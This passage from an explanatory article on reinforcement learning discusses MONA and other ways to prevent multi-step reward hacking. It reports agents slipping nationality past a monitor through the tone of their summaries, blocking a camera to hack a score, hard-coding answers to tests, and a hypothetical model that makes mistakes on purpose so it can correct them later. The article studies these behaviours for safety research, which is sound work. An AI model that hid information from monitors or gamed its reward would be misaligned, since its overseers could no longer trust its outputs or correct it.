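The second task was to decide on loan applications. The model first summarised an application while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With rewards of 1 and −1, the best possible average without using nationality was 0.4. MONA roughly reached this level and the ordinary learner exceeded it. Changing only the nationality in an application greatly reduced the ordinary learner's reward but did not affect MONA's. The ordinary learner had learned to convey nationality through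 the tone of its summaries, which almost never triggered the monitor.

In the grid world with the camera, the approval was the value function of a policy that pushes only one box into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* gives figures from the released data for a neural-network version:

| | Ordinary learner | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

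Farquhar and colleagues also varied the optimisation horizon and added random noise to the approval. Longer horizons made hacking more common. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but some horizons still produced good behaviour without hacking. Lindner expects systematic errors by an overseer to be a bigger problem than random ones.

MONA could also remove a hack that the agent already knew. When training started from a policy that always hacked, the agent stopped hacking and adopted the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA changes the agent's incentives and doesn't merely make the agent less likely to discover the hack.

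Within a single step, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. In the programming task, it could also write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Shorter steps leave less room for such tricks, but also less room for the agent to find good strategies of its own.

Multi-step hacks can still happen by accident if the first move earns approval for some other reason. A longer horizon also does not always improve behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small task in which a one-step agent earns a total of 91, while a two-step agent takes the other path and earns −91. Another experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because the ordinary learners never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

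### Judgement or observed outcomes

To predict whether a myopic learner will pick up multi-step hacks, we can ask whether the forecast in its reward comes from an overseer's judgement or from a critic fitted to outcomes that the agent brought about.

Suppose the corridor has a switch at s2 that serves no purpose and takes one move to flip. Because of a programming fault, flipping it raises the final reward from 1 to 5. With gamma = 0.9, a critic that has learned from enough episodes values flipping the switch at 0.9⁴ × 5, or about 3.28, and continuing at 0.729. A myopic learner that receives these values as rewards flips the switch. An overseer who doesn't know about the fault still expects a final reward of 1, and so values flipping the switch at 0.656, less than continuing, because it uses an extra move. If the rewards are the overseer's estimates, a myopic learner continues without flipping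 the switch.

An engineer could change a distant outcome without telling the overseer, let the agent collect more experience, and check whether the rewards for earlier actions change. If they do, observed outcomes are reaching the learner despite gamma = 0.

In a closely related experiment on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval for each summary with the result of a trial run, in which a frozen model read the summary and made the decision. Training was still myopic, but the agent learned to use nationality again. Although it could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, it exploited the frozen model by writing summaries whose tone influenced that model's decisions.

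This is why they exclude several automatic methods of scoring reasoning steps. One, Math-Shepherd, has a model finish a solution several times from each step and scores the step by whether the answers are correct. Such scores may be harmless when a program can check the answer reliably, but if the check has a loophole, they reward the steps that lead to it.

Approval can be based on pure judgement, on observed outcomes, or on many options in between. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce it, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

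| How the overseer produces the approval | Multi-step hacks it could reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Very few, because the overseer would have to plan the hack |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Those whose steps look useful to the overseer |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Those the predictor foresees but the overseer does not recognise |
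| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the score | Those the overseer might complete without realising |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any that work in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task for real and repeats the usual calculations | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The language-model experiments used approval of the second kind. RUDDER's network and critics fitted to the agent's own episodes belong near the bottom of the table. But a value function is not always a problem. In the camera task, the approval was the value function of a policy that would never score twice, so obstructing the camera did not raise the estimated value.

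A better forecast can make approval less safe. Filan pointed out that an overseer won't reward a hack if they don't foresee its result, or if they understand the whole plan. But they might reward it if they can tell that the plan will score well but not that it does so by cheating. Lindner agreed, and thought this most likely with a prediction market, where some traders might know about the hack and bet on a high score without explaining why.

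*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* made a first attempt to replace ideal approval with learned approval. Two simple classifiers, trained on sampled episodes, estimated the chances that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the approval was the difference between these estimates. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack. Most settings had only one run. The hack classifier also needs examples already labelled as hacking, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer cannot recognise.

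Lindner would most like to see tests on realistic tasks, with language-model agents that engineers are trying to make as capable as possible. Filan suggests training a myopic agent to play Go, with approval coming from the value function of a program that plays like a strong amateur. The theorem about expert policies implies that a perfectly trained agent would play at least as well as that program, and the experiment would show how much better it could become.

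## Far-sighted behaviour without a bootstrapped value

An agent can give up reward now for more reward later even when none of its estimates reflect the later reward. A selection process outside the learner may have favoured agents that behave this way, or the learner may have mistaken a correlation in its data for an effect of its actions. Experiments have shown both causes at gamma = 0, where a learner does not bootstrap.

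### A dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners that ought to be myopic really are. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. In the standard game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

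| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. An ordinary learner should cooperate if gamma is above 0.5, while a myopic learner should defect. The agent does not observe its previous action, so its policy is just a probability of defecting.

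The researchers first used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that follows. With gamma = 0, these learners almost always learned to defect. While the policy stays roughly constant, the agent's present action gives no information about its previous one, so defecting earns 0.5 more on average.

They then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, PBT replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had gamma = 0, and PBT scored it only on its reward at the last step of each interval. Large populations often learned to cooperate, especially with short intervals, which let PBT select more often.

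PBT had a similar effect on a prediction task with no critic. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step. Learners trained with PBT often exploited this by making a worse prediction now to get an easier task later, which ordinary learners did not do.

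### Two ways selection can favour cooperation

PBT is an outer loop, a process that selects or adjusts learners based on their training results. An outer loop can take many steps into account even if each of the learner's updates uses only one reward. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer REINFORCE learner that maximised the total reward over T steps. Agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1. An agent that cooperates throughout an interval gives up 0.5 × T in reward and gains T − 1, because the last benefit arrives after the interval ends. The net is a loss of 0.5 for T = 1 and a gain of 4 for T = 10.

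However, PBT produced cooperation even with T = 1. An agent that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so its reward on any given step tends to be higher. The average reward is −0.05 for an agent that cooperates 90% of the time and −0.45 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. Selecting on a single reward therefore favours cooperators, even though each would have earned more on that step by defecting.

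In an example from Krueger and colleagues, one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 on its first defection, so PBT copies it over another learner. But the original earns −0.5 on the next step, and the copy earns the same one step later, while the cooperators earn 0. Within a few more steps, PBT replaces both defectors with cooperators.

### How Q-learning can learn to cooperate

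A correlation between successive actions can also mislead a single learner with no outer loop. The researchers tested this using Q-learning with gamma = 0 and random exploration on 10% of moves. Each estimate was the average of all the rewards that had followed that action. The averages depend on how often the agent's present action matches its previous one:

| Matching actions | Estimate for defecting | Estimate for cooperating |
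|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 75% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 95% | −0.45 | −0.05 |

If the actions match more than 75% of the time, cooperating looks better. An agent that mostly repeats itself can reach this level if its averages combine periods of cooperation with periods of defection.

Suppose an agent remembers one defection that earned −0.5, and has since cooperated 20 times in a row, earning 0 each time. It then defects to explore and earns 0.5, which raises its average for defecting to 0. If it defects again, it earns −0.5 and the average falls to −0.17. When it goes back to cooperating, it earns −1, but its average over 21 cooperations falls only to about −0.05. This is still higher than its average for defecting, so the agent keeps cooperating.

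In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In such runs, its estimates for cooperating and defecting were both about −0.07. The average reward in this game is minus half the share of defections, so −0.07 implies 14% defection and 86% cooperation, which matches the observed behaviour. In runs where the agent learned to defect, the estimates were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

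The agent mostly cooperated in ten of a larger set of 30 runs, which included these five. It did so only when the researchers gave it a false memory of an unrewarding defection and set its "previous action" to cooperate. Without this help, it always learned to defect. Cooperation persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, but they did not prove that it would last indefinitely.

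The agent never fully settled on cooperation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a related 2021 result by Bell and colleagues, for tasks where rewards depend on the policy itself. Learners that choose actions by estimated value cannot converge to a policy if another action would look better while they follow it. Steady cooperation is such a policy, because an occasional defection earns more.

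Economists have found similar behaviour in pairs of independent Q-learners that set prices or play the prisoner's dilemma. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain that when one learner starts to defect, the other soon follows, so both come to associate defecting with low rewards. Their estimates for cooperating barely change because they rarely cooperate. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove for a class of such games that cooperation eventually breaks down if the learners keep exploring, though this can take an extremely long time. Their proof covers two players, so it does not show what happens when one agent plays against its past self.

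In both papers, cooperation disappears if the learners update their estimates for every action at the same rate. One way to do this is to calculate what each action would have earned against the opponent's actual move. In the dilemma against one's past self, the estimate for defecting would then end up 0.5 higher than the one for cooperating.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners rotate through copies of the environment, moving to a new copy after every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner to enter the copy it just left, and the two compete under PBT. Swapping also weakens the link between a learner's present action and the previous action in its environment.

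Swapping reduced cooperation under PBT to near the level of ordinary learners, although populations of ten with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be because PBT fills small populations with copies of the same learner, so the previous occupant often behaves like the present one. With swapping, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time.

Swapping did not help in a simulated news service, where a recommender predicted which articles users would click on. The simulation assumed that showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and that users came back more often if they liked what they saw. PBT selected for accuracy every ten steps, without tuning any settings. It made predictions improve faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Above 60% accuracy, PBT caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

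With PBT, swapping had no significant effect on how much the users changed, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. The researchers believe swapping is unsuitable here because the copies develop different groups of users, who need different recommendations.

### Outer loops in ordinary training

Engineers create an outer loop whenever they use long-run scores to choose gamma, lambda or a checkpoint (a saved version of the agent). Suppose a myopic learner in the corridor knows that exiting is worth 0.3, but starts with a random estimate of 0.5 for continuing from every state. With alpha = 0.1, it walks to the end five times before its estimate at s1 falls below 0.3 and it starts to exit. An engineer who saves a checkpoint after every episode and keeps the one with the highest total reward will choose one that walks. The final reward does not affect the learner's estimate at s1, but if that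 reward were only 0.2, the engineer would choose a checkpoint that exits.

An outer loop can also adjust gamma during training. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) update the agent with its current gamma, then measure its performance on new experience with a fixed outer discount factor. They calculate how a small change in gamma would have affected this result and adjust gamma to improve it. On 57 Atari games, with an outer discount factor of 0.995, this raised the median score from 212% to 268% of human performance. Adjusting lambda as well raised it to 293%. They note that the outer discount factor could even give a longer horizon than the original task's, spanning many episodes. We therefore can't infer the horizon of the whole training process from the agent's own gamma.

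The outer loop may itself use a critic. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, point out that meta-gradient methods often use a critic trained at the agent's lower gamma to evaluate long-run performance. On a simple test task, this kept the agent's gamma too low and made the agent myopic. When they added a second critic trained at the outer gamma, the agent's gamma rose and it solved the task. Removing this kind of outer loop would therefore also remove a long-range critic.

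Whether an outer loop makes an agent more far-sighted depends on what the loop measures. A loop that chooses gamma to minimise TD errors can succeed just by lowering gamma, which makes the targets depend less on later estimates. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried a version that measured the errors on separate data and allowed gamma to vary between 0.9 and 0.999. The average gamma fell to the minimum of 0.9 in all three environments they report. On a simulated humanoid, the agent scored 616, compared with 5,371 for a fixed gamma.

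The selection interval matters too. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found that selecting every million steps favoured quick improvements over better long-run results. After a billion steps, PBT did worse than random search, which doesn't select during training, on four of five simulated robot tasks. But in the dilemma, the benefit of cooperating arrives after one step, so frequent selection can still favour it.

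*DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) used an outer loop to learn an entire update rule from the performance of many agents. The rule trains agents to make predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify, and some of these predictions anticipated large rewards. An outer loop can thus create something like a critic without an engineer including one.

A similar concern applies to language models rewarded only for their last response. *AI mistake seeding* explains that this training might teach a model to correct mistakes but would not reward it for making them earlier. But if an outer loop selected models on their results over several rounds of training, it could favour ones that make mistakes in order to correct them later. This hypothetical case would not require a long-range critic.

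### Finding the cause

Researchers can find out where far-sighted behaviour comes from by repeating the training with one part changed. Changing an agent after training is less informative, because its policy may keep the behaviour after the cause is removed.

| Change | If the behaviour disappears | If it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Set gamma to 0 | The learner probably used later rewards, through a critic or full returns | It does not need bootstrapping |
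| Start with a new critic | The old estimates mattered | It does not need an inherited critic |
| Replace the reward with one that contains no forecast | The forecast mattered | It does not need a forecast in the reward |
| Remove the outer loop | Selection or tuning mattered | It does not need an outer loop |
| Shuffle contexts | The learner had to face the effects of its own earlier actions | Selection and correlation within one environment are less likely causes |

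Setting gamma to 0 removes actual later rewards as well as the bootstrapped value, so researchers who want to test bootstrapping alone can keep gamma the same and train on full returns. If the behaviour persists, it does not depend on bootstrapping.

Gamma also affects the speed of learning. Xu and Zhao found that lowering gamma from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation in many versions of the two-player dilemma. Their learners have only one state, so the bootstrapped term is the same for every action. For the action with the highest estimate, the update is alpha × [r − (1 − gamma) × Q], so a high gamma makes the learner slower to correct that estimate. A fall in cooperation at low gamma therefore does not by itself show that a critic carried long-range value.

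Resetting the critic can also be misleading. The Q-learners that played against their past selves needed a false memory to start cooperating, so removing it would have ended the cooperation. But that memory was a single immediate reward and contained no long-range value.

Context swapping stopped cooperation both in the Q-learners and under PBT, so it cannot be used to distinguish these two causes. Removing the outer loop can separate them, because the Q-learners cooperated without one. To confirm that correlation is the cause, researchers could update the estimates for both actions after every move and see whether cooperation stops.

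Swapping can also interfere with bootstrapping. If a learner moves to a new copy of the corridor after each action and uses the state there as s′, its target no longer depends on where the action led. The training data should therefore record s′ from the old copy.

If several causes are present, removing one may change nothing, so researchers can instead remove them all and restore one at a time. They also need enough runs. If a learner cooperates in a third of runs, as the Q-learners did, the chance that every run shows defection is 13% with five runs and about 0.03% with 20.

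*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* proposes giving a language model further training on the dilemma with myopic reinforcement learning. But if the model cooperated, it might only be imitating cooperative people in its pretraining text, and none of the changes in the table would rule this out. A reply to the proposal suggests making the test very different from that text, perhaps by writing it in an invented language. A capable model might also recognise the dilemma as a test and defect for that reason.
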